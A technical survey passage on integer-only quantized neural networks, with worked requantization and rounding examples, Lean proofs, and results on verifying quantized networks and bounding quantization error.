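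The theorem even covers networks with no activation function. Over the reals, such a network can compute only a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. In floating point, rounding makes the network nonlinear, and Hwang and colleagues show that additions and multiplications alone can reproduce any terminating program from finite floats to floats other than NaN. The exact model of such a network has almost nothing in common with its float execution. Conversely, some activation functions satisfy the theorem over the reals but not in floating point, because they are constant over all finite floats.

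The result concerns which networks exist and does not help verify a trained one. Hwang and colleagues note that the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary ones exceed 99%. Their interval analysis is still useful to people who write verifiers, because it bounds the float results without outward rounding if it rounds to nearest and performs operations in the same order as the network.

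### Scale, tightness and trust

| | Deviation bound (Murray) | Verifiers for C code | Mixed-integer encoding (FMIPVerify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of tested networks | 216,000 to about 4.2 million weights | up to 170,000 parameters, few solved | about a tenth of Murray's |
| Correct answers it misses | inputs with a small lead, and everything in float16 | most problems beyond one layer, through lack of time or memory | cases that only the wider intervals leave open |
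| Order of addition | any order on paper, one order in Rocq | the order in the C code | depends on the intervals |
| What a user must trust | ten norm axioms, the Python certifier, IEEE 754 arithmetic in the deployed network | the verifier, the compiler and the mathematical library | the encoder and the solver |

Of the three methods, only the deviation bound has useful results for a whole classifier with ordinary inputs. It loses the certificates with small margins, which are the ones that rounding could invalidate. It cannot settle a question with no margin, such as whether SoftSign ever decreases in float32. A C verifier or an exhaustive test is the right tool for such questions.

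The methods could also be combined. A computer can run a library's tanh on every float32 input and record the largest error, which could supply the term missing from Murray's recurrence. The result would apply only to that version of the library, and someone would still have to prove the extended theorem.

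## Integer-only networks that a kernel can evaluate bit for bit

The methods in the previous section analyze the rounding in a given float32 network. Another option is to deploy a different, integer-only network. Every operation at inference (running the trained network on an input) is then integer arithmetic, including the step that rescales each layer's results. That step still rounds, but by a short integer formula that a proof assistant's kernel can evaluate. A theorem can therefore describe the deployed network bit for bit, as long as the device follows the same formula. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic of this kind as a possible route to guarantees that hold in deployment.

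### Scales, zero points and 8-bit integers

Most integer-only networks descend from a scheme that a Google team designed for phones, whose processors often handle integers faster than floats. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme, which TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices, adopted. Each array of numbers in the network has a scale S and a zero point Z, and an 8-bit integer q in that array represents the real number

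r = S(q − Z)

For image pixels, S can be 1/255 and Z can be 0, so the integer k represents exactly k/255. Float32 has to round k/255 for most k, but an integer-only network never calculates that quotient. The zero point Z is the integer that represents 0, which the scheme must represent exactly because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros.

Take a neuron with integer weights wⱼ, inputs xⱼ, output y and bias b, and suppose the weights have zero point 0. Replacing each real number in the neuron's formula with its scale and integer gives

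S_y(y − Z_y) = S_w S_x (b + Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − Z_x))

Here the bias has the scale S_w S_x, so the device can add it directly to the products. Dividing by S_y gives

y = Z_y + M × (b + Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − Z_x)), with M = S_w S_x / S_y

The weights and inputs have 8 bits, while the bias and the accumulator, which holds the running total, have 32. Only the multiplier M is not an integer. It depends only on the scales, so software can compute it in advance. Jacob and colleagues always found M between 0 and 1. They write it as 2⁻ⁿ × M₀, with M₀ between 1/2 and 1, and store the integer nearest to 2³¹ × M₀. That integer is at least 2³⁰, so it represents M₀ to about 30 bits of precision.

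To apply M, the device multiplies the accumulator by the stored integer, shifts the product right and rounds, a step called requantization. It then adds Z_y and clamps the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255. When Z_y is 0, the clamp also acts as a ReLU.

The other layers need integer versions too. Two arrays with different scales need a rescaling step before the device can add them, and functions such as tanh run in fixed-point arithmetic.

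Later work kept this structure but changed how scales and ranges are chosen. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, gives each output channel of a convolutional layer its own weight scale, which keeps accuracy within 2% of the floating-point network for many architectures. Zhao, Liu and Li (2020), in *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose an upper limit for each ReLU so that 8 bits cover its range well. They cite both consistency across platforms and less computation as reasons to use integers.

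### A neuron with two 8-bit inputs

Suppose a neuron has weights 52 and −37 and bias 250, all zero points are 0, and the scales are 0.004 for the weights, 0.05 for the inputs and 0.01 for the output. Then M = 0.004 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.02.

At the inputs (100, 40), the accumulator is

52 × 100 − 37 × 40 + 250 = 5,200 − 1,480 + 250 = 3,970

Multiplying by 0.02 gives 79.4, which rounds to 79. This represents 0.79, while the real-number formula gives 0.208 × 5 − 0.148 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.794. So the integer network has an error, but it is the same on every device that follows the scheme.

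### Why the order of an integer sum does not matter

Integer addition is exact, so grouping the terms differently cannot change the total. The three-weight neuron had four different float32 results at (1, 1, 1), depending on the grouping. If we double every term to remove the fraction, the terms are 33,554,432, 2, −33,554,432 and −1, and all 15 groupings give 1 in 32-bit integers. (The 8-bit scheme could not store weights as far apart as 2²⁴ and 1, so quantizing this neuron to 8 bits would change what it computes.)

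The argument assumes that the total fits in the accumulator. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. If weights go up to 127 in size and xⱼ − Z_x up to 255, each product is at most 127 × 255 = 32,385 in size. A sum of n products and a bias b therefore fits whenever

32,385 × n + |b| ≤ 2,147,483,647

Without a bias, this allows 66,311 products, which add up to at most 2,147,481,735. That leaves only 1,912 for the bias. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image is far from the limit, since its products add up to at most 25,389,840.

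The number of products that an accumulator can sum without overflow depends on the ranges of the inputs and weights. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) allows 132,104 products for two language models whose inputs never exceed 127 in absolute value and whose weights reach −128. The largest accumulator value that Chen observed was 2,374,517, about 1/900 of the signed 32-bit maximum.

Partial sums can exceed the limit without harm if the final total fits and the hardware wraps around, keeping only the lowest 32 bits. For example, 2,000,000,000 + 500,000,000 wraps to −1,794,967,296. Subtracting 1,000,000,000 wraps again and gives 1,500,000,000, the correct total.

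Some instructions saturate instead, replacing a result that is too large with the largest value the register can hold. In a saturating 32-bit register, the same calculation gives 2,147,483,647 − 1,000,000,000 = 1,147,483,647, and doing the operations in a different order could give the right answer.

According to documentation that Chen cites, oneDNN, a library for neural network arithmetic, adds products in pairs through a saturating 16-bit register on some older Intel-type processors. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, but the largest signed 16-bit integer is 32,767, so the accumulator can be wrong even when the total would fit in 32 bits.

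Jacob and colleagues avoid a similar problem by keeping −128 out of the weights. Their fast code for phones shifts the inputs to the range −128 to 127, so each product has a magnitude of at most 127 × 128 = 16,256, and the sum of two products fits in a signed 16-bit integer. If −128 were allowed as a weight, two products of (−128) × (−128) would add up to 32,768, which is one more than the largest signed 16-bit integer.

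### Rounding after the sum

The accumulator has one correct value, but it can be converted back to 8 bits in several ways. At the inputs (97, 37), the example neuron's accumulator is 5,044 − 1,369 + 250 = 3,925, and 3,925 × 0.02 is exactly 78.5, halfway between 78 and 79.

M = 0.02 equals 2⁻⁵ × 0.64, and the device stores 0.64 as 1,374,389,535, the integer nearest to 2³¹ × 0.64 = 1,374,389,534.72. The device therefore multiplies by 1,374,389,535 / 2³⁶, which is slightly larger than 0.02, so the product is slightly above 78.5 and rounds to 79.

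A device that calculates in float32 gets a different answer. Float32 stores 0.02 as a slightly smaller number, whose exact product with 3,925 is about 78.4999982. Float32 numbers near 78.5 are about 0.0000076 apart, so the product rounds to 78.5. Rounding that to the nearest integer, with ties going to the even one, gives 78.

| How the device rescales 3,925 | Before the last rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|
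| Multiplier 1,374,389,535 / 2³⁶, one rounding | 78.500000016 | 79 |
| Same multiplier, rounded after the multiplication and again after the shift, ties away from zero | 78.5 | 79 |
| Multiplier derived from 0.02 stored in float32: 1,374,389,504 / 2³⁶, one rounding | 78.499998 | 78 |
| Float32 multiplication, ties to even | 78.5 | 78 |
| Float32 multiplication, ties away from zero | 78.5 | 79 |

If the network answers "yes" when this output is above 78, these methods lead to different decisions at (97, 37). With this multiplier, the first and fourth methods differ on one in every hundred accumulators that give outputs between 0 and 255 (25, 125, 225 and so on).

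The third method uses only integers at inference but still gives 78, because the software computed the multiplier beforehand from a float32 scale. So the definition of the network has to include the stored multiplier, not just the scale.

The number of roundings can also change the result. Jacob and colleagues' code for ARM processors rounds twice, first in the instruction that multiplies and again in the shift that follows. Suppose M is 1/4, so M₀ is 1/2 and n is 1. An accumulator of 5 should give 1.25, which rounds to 1. With two roundings, the multiplication gives 2.5, which rounds to 3, and the shift then gives 1.5, which rounds to 2.

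For negative numbers, the rule for breaking ties matters. Dividing −12 by 8 gives −1.5, which the rounding shift on ARM processors rounds up to −1, while rounding ties away from zero gives −2. Jacob and colleagues report that the upward rule pushes all results slightly up and that this noticeably reduced the accuracy of whole networks, so they add a correction that rounds ties away from zero.

A complete specification gives the stored multiplier, the shift, the width of each intermediate result, the number of roundings, the tie rule and the clamping range. Every device that follows it computes the same function, regardless of how many cores it has or the order in which it adds.

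### Integer weights with floating-point scales

Many networks described as "quantized" still use floating-point arithmetic, so the rounding differences described in earlier sections apply to them. Some store only their weights as integers and convert them back to floats before multiplying, which Jacob and colleagues note mainly saves storage. Others compute the large matrix products in integers but rescale the results in floating point. Large language models commonly run in one of these two ways.

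Chen measured this for the second kind, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They had 8-bit weights and inputs, and the outputs of each linear layer were in bfloat16. Chen ran them in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on one graphics card, and changed only the routine that computed the 8-bit matrix products, which was either CUTLASS or Triton. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave identical text when Chen restarted it with the same routine, but the two routines gave different text for all 64 prompts in the largest test.

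Chen then gave both routines identical integer inputs for each of the smaller model's 196 linear layers. The outputs differed in 188 layers, in roughly five numbers per million, and never by more than one bfloat16 step. The accumulators are exact, so the difference had to come from the rescaling, where one routine can compute (accumulator × input scale) × weight scale while the other multiplies the two scales first.

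Multiplying by a power of two only changes a float's exponent, so it causes no rounding in the normal range. When Chen replaced the weight scales with the nearest powers of two, the two routines agreed on every prompt tested, 8 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. This confirms where the difference came from. Chen did not measure the effect on answer quality, so the change is not yet a practical repair.

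Even with these scales, SGLang, another serving program, produced the same text as vLLM on only one prompt in eight. Attention, normalization and the final layer of these models still run in floating point, so a proof about the integer part would cover the accumulators but not the next token. Small differences between the two routines changed the next token at 769 of 16,384 positions when both ran on the same text with the original scales.

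An intermediate option rescales in integers but restricts the multipliers to fractions b/2ᶜ. Chen cites HAWQ-V3, an integer-only scheme that does this throughout the network. Jacob and colleagues' fixed-point multiplier has the same form, with b = 1,374,389,535 and c = 36 in the example.

### The neuron in Lean

The example neuron takes a few lines of Lean:

```lean
def requant (a : Int) : Int :=
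  (a * 1374389535 + 2^35) / 2^36

def clamp (a : Int) : Int :=
  max 0 (min 255 a)

def neuron (x₁ x₂ : Int) : Int :=
  clamp (requant (52 * x₁ - 37 * x₂ + 250))

example : neuron 100 40 = 79 := by decide +kernel
example : neuron 97 37 = 79 := by decide +kernel
```

Lean's integer division rounds down when the divisor is positive, so adding 2³⁵, half of 2³⁶, before dividing gives the nearest integer, with ties rounded up. A user whose device rounds twice, or breaks ties away from zero, has to write that into `requant`. The last two lines are theorems, and `decide +kernel` has the kernel prove them by calculation. For the inputs (97, 37), the kernel computes

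3,925 × 1,374,389,535 + 34,359,738,368 = 5,428,838,663,243

This exceeds 79 × 2³⁶ by 1,099, so the division gives 79. No real numbers appear, and the proof needs no assumption about rounding.

The definition in Rocq looks much the same, with the type `Z` for integers, and Rocq's `vm_compute` tactic can run it.

The kernel can bound a neuron's output over a range of inputs without trying every case. Suppose x₁ lies between 95 and 99 and x₂ between 35 and 39. The accumulator is smallest at (95, 39), where it is 3,747, and largest at (99, 35), where it is 4,103. Both `requant` and `clamp` are nondecreasing, which a user can prove once for all neurons. The output therefore lies between `requant 3747`, which is 75, and `requant 4103`, which is 82, and checking these bounds takes two evaluations instead of 25.

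A checking program can repeat this calculation layer by layer. The bounds still widen, as in any bound propagation, but they need no allowance for rounding because the program uses the network's own rounding rule.

`Int` in Lean has no size limit, while the device's accumulator has 32 bits. To connect them, the user can define a second version with Lean's type `BitVec 32`, whose addition wraps around, and prove that both versions agree if

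|b| + 255 × Σⱼ |wⱼ| < 2³¹

For the example neuron, the left side is 250 + 255 × 89 = 22,945. The kernel can check this inequality once per neuron from the weights alone, and it then holds for every input. This test is tighter than the limit of 66,311 products, which assumes that every weight is 127.

Requantization also keeps the numbers short in deeper networks, because it brings each activation back to 8 bits after every layer. In exact rational arithmetic, the outputs of the eight-layer MNIST network in Tobler et al. can need up to 461 bits.

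*An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026) calls a theorem "kernel-clean" if it depends on at most Lean's three standard axioms, has no unfinished steps and does not use native evaluation. A proof by integer calculation in the kernel can meet this standard. A person still has to check that the definition of `requant` matches the device's rounding rule.

### Networks checked with proof assistants

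Researchers have used proof assistants on networks with few-bit weights for several years, though not always to calculate the network's output. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, built MLCert in Coq, now called Rocq, to prove how accurate a network will be on new data. Their theorem for training data uses the number of networks that the weights could encode. If that number is N and the training set has m independent examples, the probability that accuracy on the training set exceeds true accuracy by more than ε is at most

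N × e^(−2ε²m)

Fewer bits per weight make N smaller and the guarantee stronger. Bagnall and Stewart trained a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons to recognize handwritten digits, using 240,000 examples. With 2-bit weights, the parameters take up 15,944 bits, so N is 2^15,944. The network was right on 92.5% of the training examples, and the theorem guarantees at least 77% on new data, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. A version with 16-bit floating-point weights was right on 95.8% of the training examples, but the theorem guarantees only 53% on new data.

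Using 40,000 separate test images gives much better guarantees, 91% and 94%, because the formula then doesn't depend on the size of the network. These guarantees still assume that new data resembles the test images.

MLCert does not evaluate an integer-only network in the kernel. It converts the 2-bit weights to a more precise format before calculating, and its Rocq definitions treat floating-point operations as axioms. A program extracted from Rocq measured the accuracies on images supplied by a small unverified program. The gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters little for this kind of theorem, because the bound holds for any fixed rule that maps weights and an image to a label, as long as the same rule produces both the measured accuracy and the later predictions.

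In binarized networks, every value passed between neurons is a single bit. A neuron's weights are 1 or −1, its bias is an integer, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum plus the bias is at least 0. This leaves no scale and nothing to requantize. Each neuron checks whether enough of its inputs have particular values. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 holds exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true.

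A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, can therefore check whether a network is robust. The conditions describe the network, limit how many input bits may change, and require the output to change. If no values satisfy them all, the network is robust to changes within that limit.

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends such a solver to handle the counting rules directly and to write a proof whenever it finds no solution. A separate program, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks the proof. The team verified this checker down to its machine code with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so users do not have to trust the solver or an ordinary compiler.

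The test set had 960 robustness questions about binarized networks of various sizes. The network was robust in 125 cases, and the solver found a proof for each. The checker confirmed 124 of these proofs. Each tool had a limit of 500 seconds per question. Solving and checking together took 60 seconds on average, counting an unfinished case as double the limit. The best of the older methods, which translates the counting rules into ordinary logical conditions, certified 77 cases. That translation can produce millions of conditions even for a network with a few hundred neurons.

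Each of the other 835 questions has a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. Knowing how many counterexamples there are is more informative. Yang and colleagues also built a program that estimates this number, along with a checker based on a proof in Isabelle/HOL. With the settings they tested, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. Their tools fully certified 86% of these counting questions, compared with 4% for the older method.

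Certification also exposed a bug in the solver, which sometimes reversed the conditions in a counting rule without updating its records and so reached wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues found it when they ran benchmark problems through the checker, and they say it would have been hard to catch with ordinary testing.

Here too, the kernel does not run the network, because the compiled checker handles each question outside the proof assistant. The checker's verdict covers only the conditions in its input file, so someone still has to make sure that the file describes the trained network.

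Other recent work proves general facts about quantized arithmetic. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) includes Lean proofs about, among other things, the range a signed register needs. Lean's kernel has checked all twelve claims the paper links to Lean theorems. Building and checking the project takes 10 to 25 minutes from scratch, or 4 to 10 if the libraries are already in place.

None of these results includes a timing for a kernel that runs a whole trained integer network on an image. Integer arithmetic in a kernel should be much faster than bit-level float32 arithmetic, which needs several integer steps for every addition. The eight-layer MNIST network has about 216,000 weights, so if one multiplication and addition took 100 microseconds, which is only a guess, one image would take about 22 seconds. That would be slow but usable for checking individual decisions.

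### Integer-only transformers

Transformers are harder to run in integers than ReLU classifiers because they use exponentials and square roots. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026), a company preprint, describes tritify, a program that runs transformers without floating-point arithmetic. The program uses lookup tables for the exponentials in softmax and calculates square roots in integers.

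Tritify's integers are much wider than 8 bits. Weights have magnitudes up to 265,720, which takes about 19 bits, and activations up to 2²⁸ between operations, so the accumulators have 64 or 128 bits. Rescaling multiplies in 128 bits and rounds once, with ties away from zero. Tritify also fixes the width of each number, the treatment of overflow, the rounding rule and the order of operations, because, as Karim points out, removing floats does not by itself guarantee identical results.

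The evidence for identical results comes from hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the output changes. An Apple processor and an AMD processor produced the same hash for the scores of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, on 512 tokens. The fastest version took 11.4 seconds, and the simplest took 133.7 seconds.

The largest test used GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 106.9 billion parameters and takes up 427 gigabytes as integers, too much for the memory of any one machine in the test. Three machines shared the work and answered a one-sentence question in 633.6 seconds. A single machine that loaded the model piece by piece from disk produced the same seven tokens and the same hash at each of the 46 layers.

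These tests show agreement on a small number of inputs, and Karim has shown agreement between a processor and a graphics card for only one matrix multiplication. Others cannot independently confirm the results until they have the code and exact commands, which Karim plans to provide at release. No proof assistant has checked any part of tritify.

Even so, someone could specify tritify's rules in Lean, but running the definition in a kernel would be slow. At 100 microseconds per multiplication and addition, the roughly 494 million needed to process a single token with the smaller model would take nearly 14 hours.

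The scheme of Jacob and colleagues fixes activation scales during training, but tritify chooses them at run time from the largest value in each array. If a server processes two requests together, a large value in one can change the scale for the other. Karim measured such an effect when Qwen2.5-0.5B read a text all at once and then one token at a time. The output thus depends on the whole batch and on how the server divides the work, so a theorem about one user's request would have to fix both or cover every possible batch.

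### From the proof to the device

A theorem about an integer network applies to a device only if the device follows the specification. This is easier to test for integer operations than for float32 because they have fewer possible inputs. Float32 addition has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, while multiplying an 8-bit input by a weight from −127 to 127 has only 65,280. *DEX* (2026), which presents an 8-bit chip design, reports checking all 65,280 products against a Python reference and finding no mismatches.

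For a given multiplier, requantization has 2³² possible accumulator values, about 4.3 billion. Testing them all would take about four seconds at a billion checks per second. A network with a separate multiplier for each channel needs one such test per multiplier, which is still manageable.

Such tests cover individual operations, so they do not show that the software adds the right products, uses the right multiplier for each channel or avoids a saturating code path. To check these things, a user can compare whole layers with the Lean definition or a compiled copy of it. Chen gives seven checks for comparing two routines on a graphics card, one of which requires the accumulators to match exactly. Chen did not try the checks on a deliberately broken routine, so nobody knows how reliably they catch errors.

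The model file can also leave the integer multipliers unspecified by storing the scales as floats. The software on the device may then have to compute the multipliers when it loads the network, and two programs can get different values, like the 78 and 79 in the example. Importing the integers that the device uses removes this uncertainty, and the program that converted the original float32 network no longer has to be trusted. A mistake in the conversion would produce a worse network, but the theorem would still hold for it.

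A theorem about an integer network applies only after the input has been converted to integers. Camera images usually have to be resized first, and many programs do this in floating point before rounding to 8 bits. Two phones can therefore give the same network different inputs for the same photograph. A robustness theorem covers both inputs if they lie within the certified distance, but a theorem about a single input does not.

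The specification can also include resizing. *DEX* includes an integer version of a common method for doubling an image's size, and reports no mismatches with PyTorch's floating-point version, after rounding, on 389,376 numbers. Inputs that arrive as 8-bit pixels of the right size, with scale 1/255, need no conversion, so the theorem can start from the stored image.

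## What quantization changes in the network being verified

Most integer-only networks begin as float32 networks. Software rounds the trained weights to small integers, producing a new function that approximates the old one. This changes the network far more than float32 rounding does. The example neuron in the previous section has an integer weight of 52 with scale 0.004, which represents 0.208. Suppose training had produced 0.2096. Dividing by 0.004 gives 52.4, which rounds to 52, so quantization changes the weight by about 0.8%. Storing 0.2096 in float32 changes it by at most 6 parts in 100 million.

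At the inputs (97, 37), which represent 4.85 and 1.85, the original neuron would output about 0.7928. The integer neuron outputs 79, which represents 0.79. If outputs above 0.79 count as "yes", the original network's result is "yes" and the integer network's is "no". A proof about one network doesn't establish the other's result, so people have to both verify and deploy the integer network.

### Robustness that comes and goes with the bit width

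A property that holds for a network quantized to few bits can fail when the network is quantized to more. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a small network for which this happens. Three neurons in sequence calculate one of its outputs, 3/2 × (1 − x/2), and each cuts its result off after a fixed number of binary digits. At x = 3/2, the exact output is 3/8.

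| Digits after the binary point | x/2 | 1 minus that | 3/2 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Dropping the third digit lowers the output, and then dropping the second raises it. Giacobbe and colleagues add a second output for the other class and place the class boundary so that these shifts affect robustness. Around the input 3/2, with changes of up to 1, the network is robust with one or three digits but not with two. Around the input 9/2, with changes of up to 2, only the two-digit version is robust. Rounding to nearest has the same effect, since 5/16 becomes 3/8, 1/4 and 1/2 with three, two and one digits respectively.

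They then measured how often this matters for a trained network. Their MNIST classifier has 890 neurons, including the 784 inputs. They trained it in floating point, quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, and checked each version on images in which every pixel could change by one or two gray levels. They ran the same checks on the exact model with Reluplex, an earlier verifier. All the methods finished on 244 of the 300 images.

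| Bits | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Exact model robust, integer network not | Integer network robust, exact model not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% at 6 bits is lost accuracy. The 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6% of the images before any pixel is changed, and these count as not robust. At 9 and 10 bits, the exact model gives the wrong verdict on two of the 244 images, calling one robust image vulnerable and one vulnerable image robust. Some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10, so what the toy example shows also happens in trained networks.

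Counterexamples can also fail to transfer. At 10 bits, one in five of the attacks Reluplex found for the exact model did not fool the integer network, even when that network was vulnerable to some other attack.

Quantization can also affect properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest difference it could predict between two students who differ only in gender. The difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so ordinary testing would have missed the change.

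Tests can lead to the opposite conclusion from proofs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a small MNIST network tended to resist a simple attack better with fewer bits per weight, and best with 1-bit weights. The attack uses the network's gradient to choose its changes to the input, and its failure doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. When Giacobbe and colleagues ran a stronger gradient-based attack against their integer networks, it found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits.

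### One run is easy, all inputs are hard

The short integer steps that let a kernel run the network on one input make it harder to reason about all inputs at once.

In the exact model, a ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can find its smallest output quickly. Requantization turns each neuron's straight line into a staircase, so even when a neuron is known to be on, its output still depends on which step the accumulator lands on. The 96 hidden neurons in Giacobbe and colleagues' network have at most 2⁹⁶ on-off patterns, but with 64 possible outputs per neuron they have up to 2⁵⁷⁶ combinations of steps. Trying every input is also infeasible, because if each of the 784 pixels can take three values, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images.

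An exact description of the staircase is still short. For the neuron in the previous section, the requantized value q of an accumulator a is the only integer that satisfies

2³⁶ × q ≤ 1,374,389,535 × a + 2³⁵ < 2³⁶ × (q + 1)

These are linear inequalities with whole-number unknowns, which integer linear programming can solve. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) use it to verify networks quantized with PyTorch. They call the method sound and complete, and they speed it up by searching for counterexamples with gradients and by bounding each neuron beforehand. However, general-purpose solvers usually calculate in float64, and Zombori and colleagues exploited this to fool MIPVerify. Someone would have to check such a solver's answer again in exact arithmetic before using it in a proof assistant.

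Another route is to use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. Giacobbe and colleagues translated their network into conditions on individual bits. With the sums written in the usual left-to-right order, no solver could handle more than 6 bits within the 16-hour limit. When they instead split each sum into halves, the halves into quarters and so on, Boolector could handle all five bit widths. Regrouping doesn't change the result for integers, but in float32 it would have changed the function being verified. Even with regrouping, the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10.

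### Is the problem harder in theory?

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For verification, the evidence is a counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in exact arithmetic is one of them. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and researchers believe it is larger.

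Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a formula about bits. The theorem does not establish that 8-bit networks are in a harder complexity class than the exact model.

The proof encodes a formula in which some true-or-false variables carry "for every" and others "there is". The value of a "there is" variable can depend on the "for every" variables before it, so if there are k of those, listing its values takes a table of up to 2ᵏ entries. The proof packs each table into a single number that is 2ᵏ bits wide. Writing down the width takes only about k binary digits, so the statement of the problem stays short. With 40 "for every" variables, the network would have to calculate with numbers about a trillion bits long.

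Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) separate the cases in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. In the table, "linear" refers to properties written as linear inequalities, such as ordinary robustness, and "bit-level" refers to formulas about individual bits.

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-level properties |
|---|---|---|
| exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
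| weights already in the target format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| fixed point, bit width stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| floating point, bit width stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact difficulty unknown |

An 8-bit network to be deployed on a device belongs in the second row of the table. A counterexample for such a network is a short list of 8-bit numbers, which can be checked by running the network on them. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the confusion to the richer language for properties, not to quantization. Henzinger and colleagues had themselves noted that their bit-level language is more expressive than most verification requires.

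The complexity in the last row is harder to determine because of how floats add. Fixed-point numbers can be added digit by digit with a small carry, but floats with different exponents must first be aligned, and the shift can be enormous if the exponent has no fixed size. If the exponent size is fixed, as in float32 and bfloat16, the bit-level problem is PSPACE-complete.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude from the NP-completeness results that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. That concerns worst-case growth, and two problems in the same class can still differ by years of computing time on a given network. A kernel can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but NP-completeness doesn't guarantee a short proof that no counterexample exists, which is the result people want, so a proof of robustness may have to be very long.

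### How far the tools reach

Henzinger and colleagues also made the bit-level approach much faster. Their tool computes an interval for every neuron, then drops the parts of the clamp that the interval rules out and gives each variable only as many bits as its interval needs. It also reuses multiplications, for example by doubling 3x to get 6x. They tested it on a network with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic.

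| Largest change per pixel | MNIST images settled, older method | MNIST images settled, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gray level | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

For images that each method finished, the median time fell from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds. Most of the gain came from the intervals and the simpler clamps. The tool settled 27% of the images without the intervals and 81% with everything switched on. Reusing multiplications made almost no difference.

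Four gray levels is about 0.016 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the classifier that Zombori and colleagues attacked had been trained to resist changes of 0.1. The gap in network size is wider. According to Manino and colleagues, verifiers that assume real arithmetic can verify the robustness of some networks with more than a million neurons. Tools for quantized networks still handled only small networks in 2025 and 2026. The binarized networks whose proofs Yang and colleagues checked are among the better results, and they avoid the staircase because each neuron has only two outputs. A 2026 study used 6-bit to 10-bit networks with 300 hidden neurons.

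Part of the gap may exist because far more people have worked on real-valued verifiers. Interval methods should scale to larger integer networks, but their bounds widen, so they leave more properties undecided.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof about the exact model can still help if someone also bounds how much the integer network's scores differ from the exact model's. Suppose that, over a region of inputs, the quantization error of every class score lies in the same interval of width w. Quantization can then reduce the winning class's lead by at most w. If that lead is above w throughout the region in the exact model, the integer network also picks that class everywhere in the region. A real-valued verifier handles the hard part, which is proving the lead, and the integer network needs only the error bound. Where robustness disappears at another bit width, the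 lead is too small for this argument.

Zhang, Song and Sun's *QEBVerif* (2022) finds such bounds by analysing the two networks together, layer by layer, and can then tighten them with mixed-integer programming. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compares a new method with QEBVerif's faster symbolic analysis, without the tightening step. The new method represents the possible values of a neuron as a center plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share its noise terms, so the analysis accounts for how they vary together. Rounding to an integer adds one more noise term, with weight 1/2. The slower of the method's two versions adds inequalities that exclude impossible values.

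The tests used ten networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the average width of the error interval over 6, 8 and 10 bits.

| Largest change per input | New method | QEBVerif's symbolic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
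| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

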